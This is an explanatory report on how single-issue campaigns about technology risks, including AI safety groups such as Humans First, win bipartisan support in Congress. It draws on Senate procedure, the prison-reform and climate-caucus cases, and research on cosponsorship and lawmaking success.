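# Single-issue campaigns on technology risk and how they reach across political parties

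## What is a single-issue campaign on a technology risk, and why would it want both parties?

A single-issue group is an organisation that takes positions on only one question and judges politicians by it. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, an American example, takes positions on blood-alcohol limits but not on income tax. A technology risk is a harm that a technology may cause, including harms that have not yet happened. Since the 1950s, Americans have campaigned on several of these risks, including nuclear war, human cloning, corporate control of the internet and, most recently, advanced artificial intelligence. Such campaigns usually centre on an "ask", the specific law, vote or decision that the campaigners demand, such as a treaty to end weapons tests or a moratorium on one kind of experiment.

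A political party cannot limit itself to one issue. It hopes to govern, so it needs a position on nearly everything, and it holds its factions together by getting each to put up with the others' demands. A trade association has a narrow subject, but it represents the companies that pay its dues and follows their interests across many issues. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the American nuclear industry, lobbies on reactor licensing, tax credits and fuel supply. Other groups take up many causes, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, which works on free speech, policing, voting and immigration. People who join a group like that tend to share a general outlook, and usually a party.

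Because a single-issue group campaigns on only one question, it can work with a senator whose other votes would appal most of its staff. It can also assemble a left–right coalition, in which groups from opposite political sides back the same demand, often for different reasons. But it has little to offer allies who want help with their own causes, and its threats at election time are often weak because few voters choose a government on one question. Such groups are therefore constantly tempted by issue widening, which means adding demands beyond the original one.

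Technology risks make the work harder. A campaigner against drunk driving can bring a bereaved parent to a hearing and quote last year's death toll. A campaigner on engineered viruses or advanced AI is often describing an event that nobody has seen. The costs of a rule fall now, on companies that know exactly what they stand to lose. The benefits come later, to people who may never learn that the rule protected them, and a politician who faces voters every two or six years has little to gain from that exchange. (Some technology risks do have a visible part. Fallout from nuclear tests was measurable in the 1950s.)

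Experts also disagree, often in good faith, because there are no past cases from which to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster. A legislator who would rather do nothing can therefore find a qualified witness who sees no need to act. Most people cannot check the science, so they often rely on messengers their own side already respects, or on party cues, which are signals from party leaders about what people like them think. The companies that build the technology have money and lobbyists, as well as technical knowledge that the government lacks.

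When a technology is new, voters do not yet see either party as more competent on it, and its salience, the attention that the public and politicians pay to it, is low. For a while, members of both parties can support a campaign about it without contradicting their leaders. Many campaigns use this period to seek bipartisan support, which here means support from a meaningful number of members of each main party, not just one or two defectors. The rules of American lawmaking give them a strong reason to do so.

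### Sixty votes, and then the president

A united majority party can pass bills alone in the House of Representatives, where a simple majority is enough, but it usually cannot in the Senate. *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, a 2017 guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff, explains that Senate rules put few limits on debate, and that no motion lets a simple majority end debate and pass a bill. Opponents can therefore hold a bill up, a tactic called the filibuster. To end one, sixteen senators file a motion for "cloture", and three-fifths of all senators, not just those present, must then vote for it. That normally means 60 votes, so a supporter who misses the vote helps the blockers. Most bills can be filibustered twice, first on the motion to take the bill up and then on the bill itself.

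Senators now rarely filibuster with long speeches. A senator can simply object, as Mesa (2026) explains in the Newsweek report *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, and 41 senators can stop a bill that the other 59 want. Much of the filibuster's effect comes before any vote. According to the Congressional Research Service, a leader may decline to call up a bill that faces a filibuster, and sponsors may accept changes they dislike in order to avoid one. Winning votes from the other party therefore tends to require changes to the bill.

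A single party almost never holds 60 Senate seats, and neither party will in the Congress that opens in January 2027. The November 2026 midterms were a wave election, in which one party gains many seats nationwide. Democrats flipped nine Senate seats and will hold 56 to the Republicans' 44, their largest advantage in 16 years, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). The 56 include two independents who sit with the Democrats, Angus King of Maine and Bernie Sanders of Vermont. The House count is nearly complete, and The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) reports 258 or 259 of the 435 seats for Democrats, because tallies differ.

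A bill that every Democrat supports still needs four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Each Democrat who opposes it adds one to the number of Republicans needed, so a bill that loses six Democrats needs ten Republicans. A campaign that starts from the right needs more votes from the other party, since a bill with all 44 Republicans behind it needs 16 Democrats.

After the Senate comes the president. Donald Trump, a Republican, keeps his veto until January 2029. Congress can override a veto only if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber agree, which at full attendance means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, as Outlook India's *Trump’s Veto Powers* (2026) sets out. With one party in charge of Congress and the other in the White House, an arrangement that Americans call divided government, the sums look like this:

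| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democratic seats | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | 258 or 259 | none |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate after debate ends | 51 of 100 | 56 | none |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 258 or 259 | 31 or 32 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |

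Congress has overridden only 112 of 2,599 presidential vetoes since 1789, according to India TV's *US midterm elections 2026* (2026). That total includes pocket vetoes, where a bill dies because Congress has adjourned and cannot respond, so the record against ordinary vetoes is somewhat better. Even so, a campaign is usually wiser to seek the president's signature, or at least his indifference, than to plan on an override. Before the election, Trump said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, but on 20 November he said he might work with Democrats on healthcare.

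Two votes on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, show how the rules work. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 to 3. It would have required states to consider making data-centre owners pay for the extra electricity infrastructure they need. Shortly before the election, the bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate, where Democrats objected that it was optional and unenforceable, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026). The bill's Republican author replied that the House had proved the issue was not partisan and that Senate Democrats had decided to make it so. In the same week, senators also tried to pass the Kids Online Safety Act by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block, and an objection stopped it.

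In November, the Senate passed a broader energy bill by 62 to 33. The bill would speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines and make data centres pay for the energy they use. Scripps News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill aimed at lowering electricity costs* (2026) reports that fifteen Democrats voted for it. Without them, it would have had 47 votes, well short of 60.

That second vote also drew the standard objection to bipartisan bargains. Environmental groups denounced the bill for weakening safeguards, and Oregon's two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, were among those who wanted the party to wait for the next Congress, when it would be in a stronger position. Waiting can be the better plan for a campaign that shares most of one party's aims. Some measures also don't need 60 votes. Budget reconciliation, a procedure for spending and tax bills, needs only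 a simple majority, but strict limits on its contents would make it hard to include a ban or a licensing rule. A simple majority of senators can also abolish the 60-vote rule, a move known as the "nuclear option". Democrats used it for most nominations in 2013, and Republicans used it for Supreme Court nominations in 2017.

Politicians in both parties have pressed to abolish what remains of the Senate filibuster. Trump spent much of 2026 urging Republican senators to scrap it so that they could pass a voting bill. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat who called the rule anti-democratic, challenged Chuck Schumer for the party's Senate leadership and lost on 1 December. Mesa judges that the Senate is unlikely to face a decisive fight over the rule before the 2028 election, because Trump could veto most of what Democrats passed without the filibuster. If that is right, an advocate who wants to regulate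 a technology through Democratic votes alone must wait until 2029 at the earliest, and needs Democrats to win the presidency and keep both chambers. Whether to accept a weaker bipartisan law sooner depends largely on how soon the advocate expects the harm.

In October 2026, Merkley and Steve Daines of Montana, a retiring Republican, proposed new Senate rules that would keep the 60-vote threshold in general but let bipartisan bills that have cleared committee pass by simple majority on a fast track, according to the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Daines, Merkley Announce Sweeping Bipartisan Proposal to “Save the Senate”* (2026). Under that rule, a few early sponsors from the second party could matter more than they do now, because their sponsorship might let a bill pass without 60 votes. Adopting the plan would take 67 votes, and Merkley and Daines hope to hold that vote before Daines retires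 in January.

### State laws and preemption

A campaign that is stuck in Congress can go to the states. The second party matters less there, because one party controls the whole government in many states and most state legislatures have nothing like the Senate's 60-vote rule. But Congress can undo a state victory by passing a law that overrides state laws on the same subject. This is called preemption, and it rests on the Constitution's rule that federal law is supreme. Some federal laws set a floor that states can exceed, but others set a ceiling, and a weak ceiling can leave people with less protection than the state laws it replaced.

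Nuclear power is the classic example of a technology where federal law limits what states can do. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of reactors. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California keep its moratorium on new plants, but only because the state had justified it on economic grounds. Federal law would have overridden a moratorium based on safety fears.

Companies that sell nationwide usually prefer one rule to fifty, and they argue that conflicting state laws raise costs and slow useful products. Advocates of strict rules sometimes agree, if the single rule is strong enough. Otherwise they try to block the bill that would preempt state laws, which takes only 41 senators. A blocking group is safer with members from both parties, because the leaders of one party may trade the issue away in a larger deal. Blocking is harder when sponsors attach preemption to a bill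 that Congress must pass, such as one that funds the government, because opponents then have to hold up everything else in it.

### Charities, advocacy nonprofits and super PACs

American law also limits how a group may campaign. A charity, or 501(c)(3) (named for a section of the tax code), can offer its donors a tax deduction. It may do research and a limited amount of lobbying, but it may not support or oppose candidates. An advocacy nonprofit, or 501(c)(4), may lobby without limit and may back candidates as long as that is not its main activity. Its donors get no deduction, and it generally does not have to name them publicly. A super PAC, a type of political committee, may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, and it must disclose its donors.

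One campaign often runs two or three organizations under similar names. The charity can brief both parties with little awkwardness. The super PAC has to choose a side in every race it enters, so it can stay bipartisan only by backing Republicans in some places and Democrats in others.

### Why fewer members cross over

In the middle of the twentieth century a campaign could find natural allies in both parties, because each had a large liberal wing and a large conservative one. Many politicians disliked this mix. Rosenfeld (2014), in *A Choice, Not an Echo*, a history of how the parties changed, recounts that in 1944 Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat, secretly explored merging the two liberal wings with Wendell Willkie, the Republican he had beaten four years earlier. Others, including Richard Nixon and Robert Kennedy, warned that parties divided by ideology would make politics more dangerous.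 The public was also sceptical of such a division. When Gallup asked Americans from the 1930s to the 1970s whether they wanted one liberal and one conservative party, the share in favour never reached a third.

They got such parties anyway. Much of the change came as conservative voters in the South moved from the Democrats to the Republicans. Rosenfeld argues that activists, interest groups and party elites also built the new system deliberately. On this account, groups that chose a party helped create the conditions that now make it hard to work with both.

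Political scientists measure polarization in Congress by placing each member on a scale from liberal to conservative based on their votes. Voteview's *Polarization in Congress*, a standard source for these scores, uses a scale from roughly −1 to 1 and counts members within 0.25 of the midpoint as moderates. It also measures overlap between the parties, for instance by counting the Republicans who are more liberal than the most conservative Democrat. Rosenfeld reports that no such Republicans remain. A 2022 Pew Research Center analysis found only about two dozen moderates left in Congress, down from 160 in 1971–72 (Axios 2022).

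A member who crosses over today is therefore usually leaving the party's mainstream, whereas a liberal Republican in 1965 was voting with a recognised wing of the party. So the consent of party leaders matters more now. Schumer voted for the November energy bill, which Trump had urged the Senate to pass.

Some members of the new Senate will have reasons to break with their party. Eight of the nine seats that Democrats gained are in states that Trump carried in 2024, according to Inquisitr's *Mary Peltola beats Dan Sullivan as Democrats clinch 56-44 Senate majority* (2026), and several of the newcomers are moderates. They may be receptive to a campaign with support on the right, but a campaign whose proposal appeals only to Democrats risks losing their votes, and each one it loses adds to the four Republicans it already needs.

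## How do groups unite people who disagree about everything else?

Members of Congress who cross party lines today usually have to break with their party's mainstream, so a campaign that needs them has to make that step as easy as it can. Most campaigns start with what they ask members to do.

### A narrow ask and different reasons

A politician can grant a narrow request without giving up anything else the party wants. In the late 1990s, when politicians of both parties still competed to look tough on crime, a few conservatives in Washington wanted the country to treat prisoners better and, in time, to lock up fewer people. They started with prisoners' religious freedom rather than shorter prison terms, then campaigned for a bill to end prison rape, and then for the Second Chance Act, which passed in 2008 and funds help for people coming home from prison. Liberal groups worked on the same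 campaigns. Dagan and Teles (2015), in *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration*, report that the conservatives picked issues for their emotional and political pull, not because policy analysis ranked them first.

This approach is slow, since none of those bills was mainly meant to shorten sentences. But the Southern Baptist Convention and the Family Research Council, two major groups on the religious right, endorsed the bills. Some of the religious groups then stayed on for the harder fight over the gap between sentences for crack and powder cocaine.

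The allies kept their own reasons throughout. Liberals tended to see mass incarceration as a product of structural racism, while conservatives saw big government out of control and offenders who could still find redemption. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this kind of deal an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a result and a modest explanation for it but leave the deeper theory open. In one of his examples, one person supports protecting endangered species out of duty to nature itself, another to keep ecosystems stable, and another in the hope that some obscure species will yield a medicine. The progressive group MoveOn and the conservative Christian Coalition backed the same internet rules in 2006 in much this way.

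Sunstein also describes the reverse kind of agreement, in which people share a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Most Americans favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. Congress created many regulatory agencies through agreements like this. Legislators agreed that rules should be "feasible" or leave "a margin of safety", and left others to decide what those words meant.

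A campaign needs to know whether its supporters agree on a result, because otherwise legislators cannot tell how it wants them to vote. In March 2026 a coalition published a declaration of principles for keeping humans in control of AI. Hardin (2026) presented it for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* lists the American Federation of Teachers and the progressive group Public Citizen among the signatories, along with the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. But signing a list of principles does not commit them to supporting the same bill.

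Sunstein had judges mainly in mind, though he thought the idea might extend to democratic politics. It fits legislatures less well, because judges have to decide the cases before them, which pushes colleagues with different philosophies toward some answer, whereas legislators can leave a problem alone for decades. Disagreements over reasons also tend to return once somebody drafts the text. For example, a dispute over federal money for faith-based organisations could have defeated the Second Chance Act if the coalition had not brokered a compromise.

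### Trusted insiders

Conservatives give little weight to conservative arguments for a reform when liberals make them. The central figure in Dagan and Teles's account is Charles Colson, an aide to President Richard Nixon who served seven months in prison after the Watergate scandal. He became a born-again Christian and in 1976 founded a prison ministry, Prison Fellowship. For years other conservatives treated his views on prisons as eccentric, but they could not dismiss him because he was strictly orthodox on abortion, gay rights and most other things evangelicals cared about.

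Pat Nolan, once the Republican leader in the California Assembly, had supported building prisons until an FBI sting sent him to federal prison for 25 months. He took over the policy arm of Colson's ministry and began recruiting, starting with people he had known for decades. He asked for small favours, such as a phone call or a written endorsement, which led to bigger ones, and each recruit made the next easier to get. Grover Norquist, an anti-tax campaigner, had urged conservatives in 1993 to replace the Cold War with crime as an election issue, but he listened to the reformers because David Keene, a former chairman of the American Conservative Union, was one of them. Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, had joined by 2010.

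Dagan and Teles later wrote a book on the subject, in which they call this process "identity vouching". According to a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, the term means that people become willing to consider an unorthodox idea when a leader or organisation they already trust takes it up. Listeners judge the speaker at least as much as the argument, so Colson's views on abortion helped him make his case on prisons. His conversion story also helped, because it made it hard to claim that the other side had bought him.

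Texas then showed that a conservative state could act on the idea. It had added more than 100,000 prison cells between 1987 and 2000. In 2005 Jerry Madden, a Republican state representative, and John Whitmire, a Democratic state senator, got the legislature to pass a plan to shorten probation, reasoning that officers with fewer cases would supervise people better. Governor Rick Perry vetoed it. By 2007 analysts expected 14,000 more inmates within five years. Madden and Whitmire passed a revised plan, with about $240 million for addiction treatment and other programmes meant to keep people from returning to prison, and Perry accepted it.

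Texas had a budget surplus that year, so a shortage of money cannot be the whole explanation. Madden and Marc Levin, an analyst at the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, told the story in other states, where it was hard to call two Texas Republicans soft on crime. Teles recalled in *Why Criminal Justice Reform Still Needs the Right* (Cato Unbound, 2016) that Republican-run states from Georgia to Mississippi had passed their own reforms by the end of 2015. Congress followed in 2018 with the First Step Act, a prison and sentencing law that Trump signed.

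Much of the money and expertise came from outside the conservative movement. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a centrist foundation, hired a conservative pollster to test messages, paid for Nolan's and Levin's advocacy, and did not publicise its role. The liberal Public Welfare Foundation also gave grants to both men's organisations and let them make arguments it would not have made. These funders backed groups that conservatives had already founded. They also accepted a smaller reform than the liberal Open Society Institute's original plan, which was to move money from prisons into schools, clinics and parks in the neighbourhoods that sent the most people to prison. In practice, most of the money went to halfway houses, probation and other parts of the justice system. A group that included leaders of the ACLU criticised both this spending and the modest cuts in the number of prisoners.

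Dagan and Teles do not think the method transfers easily to other issues. Crime had fallen, so Republicans were no longer giving up a winning issue, and no powerful part of the Republican coalition stood in the way. They recommend the approach for causes that fit a libertarian critique of government, such as surveillance or military spending. They think it is unlikely to work for causes that require more regulation, where in their view a campaign has to rely on one party. Most technology-risk campaigns ask for regulation, so if they are right, the approach is unlikely to work for most of those campaigns. They gave climate change as an example of a poor candidate shortly before another group of campaigners tried the approach on that issue.

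### Sponsors in pairs

When a bill has a lead sponsor from each party, every other member can hear the case for it from someone in their own party. The Climate Solutions Caucus, a voluntary club of legislators with no power to pass bills itself, used the same pairing for membership. Under its "Noah's Ark" rule, a new member could join only together with a new member from the other party. Carlos Curbelo, a Republican, and Ted Deutch, a Democrat, both from Florida, founded the caucus in the House in February 2016 with help from Citizens' Climate Lobby, a volunteer group that wants a tax on carbon emissions.

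The caucus grew to 90 members by late 2018. In that November's wave election, it lost more than a third of its Republicans, including Curbelo (Dumain, 2023, *Remember the Climate Solutions Caucus?*). Others had retired, the Quaker lobbying group FCNL (2019) noted when the caucus relaunched with uneven numbers from the two parties.

| Date | Republicans | Democrats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2018 election | 45 | 45 | 90 |
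| June 2019 | 22 | 41 | 63 |
| July 2023 | 28 | 29 | 57 |
| August 2025 | 28 | 28 | 56 |

The 2019 figures come from Eos, a science magazine, and the 2025 ones from Brugger (2025), in *Scott Peters named co-chair of bipartisan climate caucus*. Republican membership halved while Democratic membership barely changed. Any coalition that depends on members from competitive districts has this weakness, because those members have the most to gain from a bipartisan record but are also the first to lose their seats when the other party does well. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who became co-chair, spent nearly a year recruiting Republicans to match the Democrats, and was still one short when the caucus relaunched in July 2023.

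The caucus has not won passage of any climate law. Its one clear success came in 2017, when its members helped defeat an amendment that would have removed a requirement for the military to study climate risks. That goal was narrow, and the caucus only had to protect language already in the bill. ThinkProgress' *Carbon tax vote was a big test for the House climate caucus* found no other significant accomplishment by July 2018. Brugger describes the caucus's legislative success since 2023 as "limited, if any".

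The test ThinkProgress had in mind was a non-binding resolution declaring a carbon tax harmful to the economy. It passed by 229 votes to 180. Only four of the caucus's 43 Republicans at the time voted against it, all of them early members, according to Inside Climate News' *House Votes to Denounce Carbon Taxes. Where Was the Climate Solutions Caucus?*. If 25 of the others had switched from yes to no, it would have failed by one vote.

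Critics concluded that Republicans were joining to look green while voting as before. A spokesman for Citizens' Climate Lobby answered that the resolution's sponsor was the third-ranking Republican in the House, and that party leaders hand out committee seats. He thought nobody should expect members to risk their standing on a symbolic vote. In *Resolution vote shows Republican shift on carbon taxes*, the group's Winchester went further and saw progress in the result. No Republican had opposed the same resolution in 2016, and six did in 2018. The number of cosponsors also fell, from 155 in 2013 to 82 in 2016 and 48 in 2018.

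The six votes are a small but real change. The cosponsor figures are weaker evidence, because most of the drop came by 2016, when the caucus was only a few months old. The spokesman's excuse is also a significant concession, because if members will not defy their leaders when nothing is at stake, it is hard to see why they would on an actual carbon tax. The Noah's Ark rule kept the number of members from each party equal but did not require them to vote any particular way, and it gave Democrats who wanted to join a reason to accept any willing Republican.

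### Separate teams and parallel campaigns

Humans First, an AI campaign launched in March 2026, organised its left and right supporters separately from the start. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, incubated it with a loan. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, ran the left coalition, and Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran, ran the right one. Kremer had helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, so Trump supporters had little reason to doubt her loyalty to him. Each team could make its case in terms that suited its own side, without having to defend the other in public. Some AI groups also separate their election spending by party, with one super PAC for each.

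The arrangement lasted about a month. In April Humans First became a purely conservative organisation with Kremer in the chair, and the left team began to set up on its own. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives Kremer's explanation, which is that activists have to trust the people they work with, and hers would not trust supporters of Kamala Harris. It also points to pressure from investors and commentators who want few limits on AI, some of whom have Trump's ear. They called Humans First a front for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and that many of them regard as left-wing. A foundation with roots in that movement has given the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million. (The same foundation is Transformer's main funder.)

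The split did not stop the attacks, and Transformer suggests it may have made them worse. Criticism also came from the left, with Spitfire News questioning why a Humans First organiser had praised Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who had strongly implied that her online safety bill was meant to keep children away from LGBTQ material. Joe Allen, a conservative writer who had helped develop the idea and wanted no party label, left over the split.

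The order of events may explain part of the difference from prison reform. Pew's money went to organisations that conservatives had already built, and the Texas centre that Levin worked for had started with an oilman's donation. The Center for AI Safety's staff, by contrast, incorporated Humans First and then looked for a conservative to run half of it. That made the group easy for opponents to criticise, whatever Kremer herself believed.

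Groups can also campaign in parallel without formally joining. The left–right coalition behind the Second Chance Act worked this way, though the Open Society Institute's Washington office still managed it. The coalition planned strategy, lobbied and wrote publicity material, but it had no brand, and each member group could choose which initiatives to sign on to. "We never did anything in the name of the coalition," its organiser, Gene Guerrero, told Dagan and Teles. As a result, no conservative had to defend a partnership with the liberal foundation, and opponents had no joint label to attack.

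AI has many parallel campaigns, but Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among Hollywood writers on strike over AI clauses, towns protesting against data centres and researchers who write about superhuman machines.

### One issue or several?

Supporters of groups that fear an AI catastrophe now disagree about whether those groups should take up these other complaints. The 2026 essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues that they should not. It imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth and tweets about zoning reform between television appearances. People would start to wonder whether she believed in the asteroid. The essay accepts that a campaign must engage in whatever politics its demands require, such as treaties or licensing, but objects to everything beyond that as "hobby politics". It recommends that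 safety organisations take no position on other subjects, that their most public figures keep their other causes to themselves, and that the movement cultivate champions in both parties. It cites the climate movement as a warning, arguing that activists took up so many other left-wing causes that sceptical Republicans came to see climate action as inseparable from them.

A commenter on the essay argued that the movement should have joined the left outright, because people more suspicious of commercial motives would not have gone to work for AI companies. The author replied that Republicans would stay in power until at least 2028 whatever happened in the midterms. Since November that is true only of the White House, but the president can still veto legislation.

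The opposite argument is that campaigns need broader issues to turn people out. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, describes a march against the AI race in San Francisco that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them men and nearly all white. McCoy, then still at Humans First, argued that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, that organised constituencies will shape the result, and that jobs, children, surveillance and data centres will bring those constituencies out. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, said campaigners have to take "side roads" to get there.

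*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper argues that this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers that have no link to their own lives. The 1983 television film *The Day After* did move public opinion about nuclear war, which the paper attributes to the millions of people then alive who remembered bombed cities.

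On a close reading, the two camps disagree less than they seem to. The astronomer's mistake is bringing up zoning, which has nothing to do with asteroids. Lost jobs and harm to children, by contrast, are harms from AI, so a group could campaign on them and still follow the essay's rules. Anton Leicht opposes the broad approach more directly in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He thinks the movement's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both. He also expects that a movement that tries to answer every complaint about AI will drop extinction risk.

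Neither side of this argument has good measurements. The essay on discipline offers no data on how many supporters an added cause drives away, and its author names other explanations for its climate example. Fossil-fuel companies spent heavily to mark the issue as left-wing, and the proposed solutions already resembled policies the left wanted. Colson's career also counts against the rule that public figures should keep quiet about everything else, since conservatives trusted him on prisons *because* he was so outspoken on abortion. The rule makes more sense for an organisation that has to work with both left and right than for the messengers it recruits from one of them.

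The message test measured reactions in a survey, not whether people would join a group or change their vote, and two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. The trend in public worry is also unclear. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post that argues for the same approach, cites a Seismic survey in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues also draw on Seismic's polling, but describe that concern as steady at around 60%. The post also reports reassuring experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, with 10,800 British and American participants, in which messages about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. Leicht's fear, though, is about what ends up in the bill, and a study of public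 concern can't settle that.

Humans First has since tried the broad approach on data centres. At a protest it co-hosted in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in July, Transformer's reporter met Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties. The issue does attract a politically mixed crowd, although only about thirty people came, in a storm, and few knew much about Humans First beyond its name. Nationally, the turn to data centres worsened the group's dispute with free-market conservatives. Child safety also causes partisan disputes, as the row over Blackburn's bill showed.

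The broad approach looks strongest when new supporters want something that also reduces the original danger. A moratorium on data centres would address a town's complaints about noise and electricity bills, and might slow the training of more powerful AI systems. An age limit for chatbots could protect teenagers without affecting those systems. A group worried about human extinction that spends a year on age limits may gain members and win a law but be no closer to its original goal.

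## Does support from both parties win more?

The Climate Solutions Caucus recruited equal numbers from both parties but passed no climate law, while the Texas prison plan had a sponsor from each party and passed. Since single cases can support either answer, political scientists have studied thousands of bills to measure whether proposals get hearings, whether they become law and whether those laws last. The evidence that support from both parties helps is clearest for passing a law. Most of the evidence on hearings concerns coalitions of different kinds of interest groups, which can form with only one party behind them. The evidence on whether laws last is mixed.

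### Getting a hearing

Most bills die in committee, the group of legislators that examines a bill first. In the dissertation *Prioritized Interests* (2017), which led to a 2020 journal article, Lorenz studied which bills get past that stage. For 4,757 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014, Lorenz recorded whether a committee held a session to amend the text, called a markup, or sent the bill on to the full chamber. The transparency group Maplight tracked which organisations supported or opposed each bill and labelled each organisation with one of 430 industries and causes. Lorenz counted the labels on each side and subtracted the opponents' total from the supporters'.

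Bills with more varied supporters did better. A bill backed by about nine more industries or causes than average (one standard deviation) was roughly nine percentage points more likely to get committee action than a bill backed by about nine fewer than average. Campaign money made no reliable difference, even though each unit on Lorenz's scale equaled the largest gift a political committee may make, given to all 535 members of Congress. Additional supporters slightly lowered a bill's chances unless they added variety. By Lorenz's estimates, a tenth software firm lowers the chances a little, while a first nurses' union raises them.

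The pattern held for the majority party's bills and under divided government. Lorenz found no clear pattern for the minority party's bills or for years when one party held both Congress and the White House, although he had fewer than 800 bills from those years. In 2027 a bill with a Democratic sponsor will meet both conditions.

Lorenz's example in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* shows that a bill can have support from varied interests without support from both parties. More organisations opposed the 2017 tax cut than supported it, but its supporters came from a wider range of industries and causes. It passed without any Democratic votes. In the same Congress, the Republican bill to replace the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health-insurance law, had more varied opponents than supporters, and it failed.

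Diverse coalitions can also do worse than uniform ones. In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Coalitions of unlike partners, such as business associations and campaigning nonprofits, got what they wanted more often than uniform ones on issues that drew many lobbyists, but less often on issues that drew few. Junk's explanation is that officials worry more about a backlash when many groups are watching, and that unlike partners have more reason to overcome their differences under pressure.

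Many technology risks draw little public attention at first. If Junk's result carries over to the United States, a new campaign may do better starting with a few like-minded groups, even though that is when legislators from both parties are easiest to recruit. The result may not carry over, because the countries she studied have several parties and often coalition governments.

A campaign that wins a law then has to deal with the agency that writes the detailed rules. American agencies publish a draft and collect public comments before issuing a final version. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined comments that coalitions had signed jointly on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation, but not from those that were bipartisan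 or dominated by business. Republican support may matter less to an agency than in the Senate because an agency doesn't need 60 votes.

### Passing a law

Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman (2022), in *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking*, come closest to testing directly whether support from a second party helps. Using every public bill in Congress from 1973 to 2016, they averaged the share of cosponsors from the other party across each legislator's bills. For example, Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, had two bills with cosponsors in 2013–14. Democrats were two of the five cosponsors on one and two of the three on the other, so his average was 53%. They then compared these averages with each legislator's "legislative effectiveness score", which reflects how far the legislator's own bills get toward becoming law and averages 1.0.

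Members whose share of cross-party cosponsors was about 19 percentage points higher had scores 8% higher in the House and 6% higher in the Senate. These differences are modest. Chairing a committee adds 2.77 points to a House member's score, more than thirty times the House difference. The pattern appeared in both parties, in the majority and the minority, and did not weaken as Congress polarised. It also appeared at stages before passage, such as getting a hearing.

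The best mix of cosponsors was about half from each party, and most legislators fall well short of that. Starting from the average, House members whose share of cosponsors from the other party fell by one standard deviation scored 22% lower, while those whose share rose by the same amount scored only 8% higher. So for a campaign, keeping the few cosponsors it has from the second party may matter more than adding others. Legislators who cosponsored more of the other party's bills also attracted more cosponsors from that party, so a campaign choosing between two possible sponsors could check how many of the other party's bills each has cosponsored.

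Dobson (2025), in *The Bipartisan Path Revisited*, repeated the analysis on 401,720 bills in 43 state legislatures from 2009 to 2018 and found a weaker version of the same pattern. A legislator who went from having no cosponsors from the other party to having only cosponsors from the other party would gain 0.164 points in effectiveness, or 15% of a standard deviation. A more realistic rise of 20 percentage points would add about 3% of a standard deviation. The link was not statistically significant without controls for things like seniority and party status. Dobson also found some evidence that the benefit shrinks where the majority is extremely secure, as it is in many of the states where a campaign stuck in Congress might turn next.

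Curry and Lee (2020), in *Unified or divided government?*, tracked 265 policy goals that majority parties in Congress announced between 1985 and 2018. The parties failed completely on 49% of their goals under divided government and on 43% when they held the White House and both chambers. They passed a law over strong opposition from the other party on only 19 goals. Most successes had support from both parties, often because the majority had dropped its more controversial provisions. It did this in 60% of its successes under divided government.

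Major laws follow the same pattern. The Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship* counts the important laws enacted in the decade to 2022. Most minority-party members voted for 64% of these laws, and at least a tenth voted for 90% of them.

Curry and Lee's interviews also suggest that finding exactly four Republican senators in 2027 will be harder than it sounds. Party members now vote together so often that a majority can rarely bargain for only the votes it lacks. "Members tend to go in groups," a Republican staffer told Curry and Lee. A majority usually has to negotiate with the other party's leaders and gets either many of that party's votes or none.

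Single-issue campaigns can sometimes avoid that negotiation by getting their proposal into a spending bill that must pass. In 2019 Congress used this route to raise the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 and to fund research on gun violence. Curry and Lee think few such measures could have passed on their own.

### Would those bills have passed anyway?

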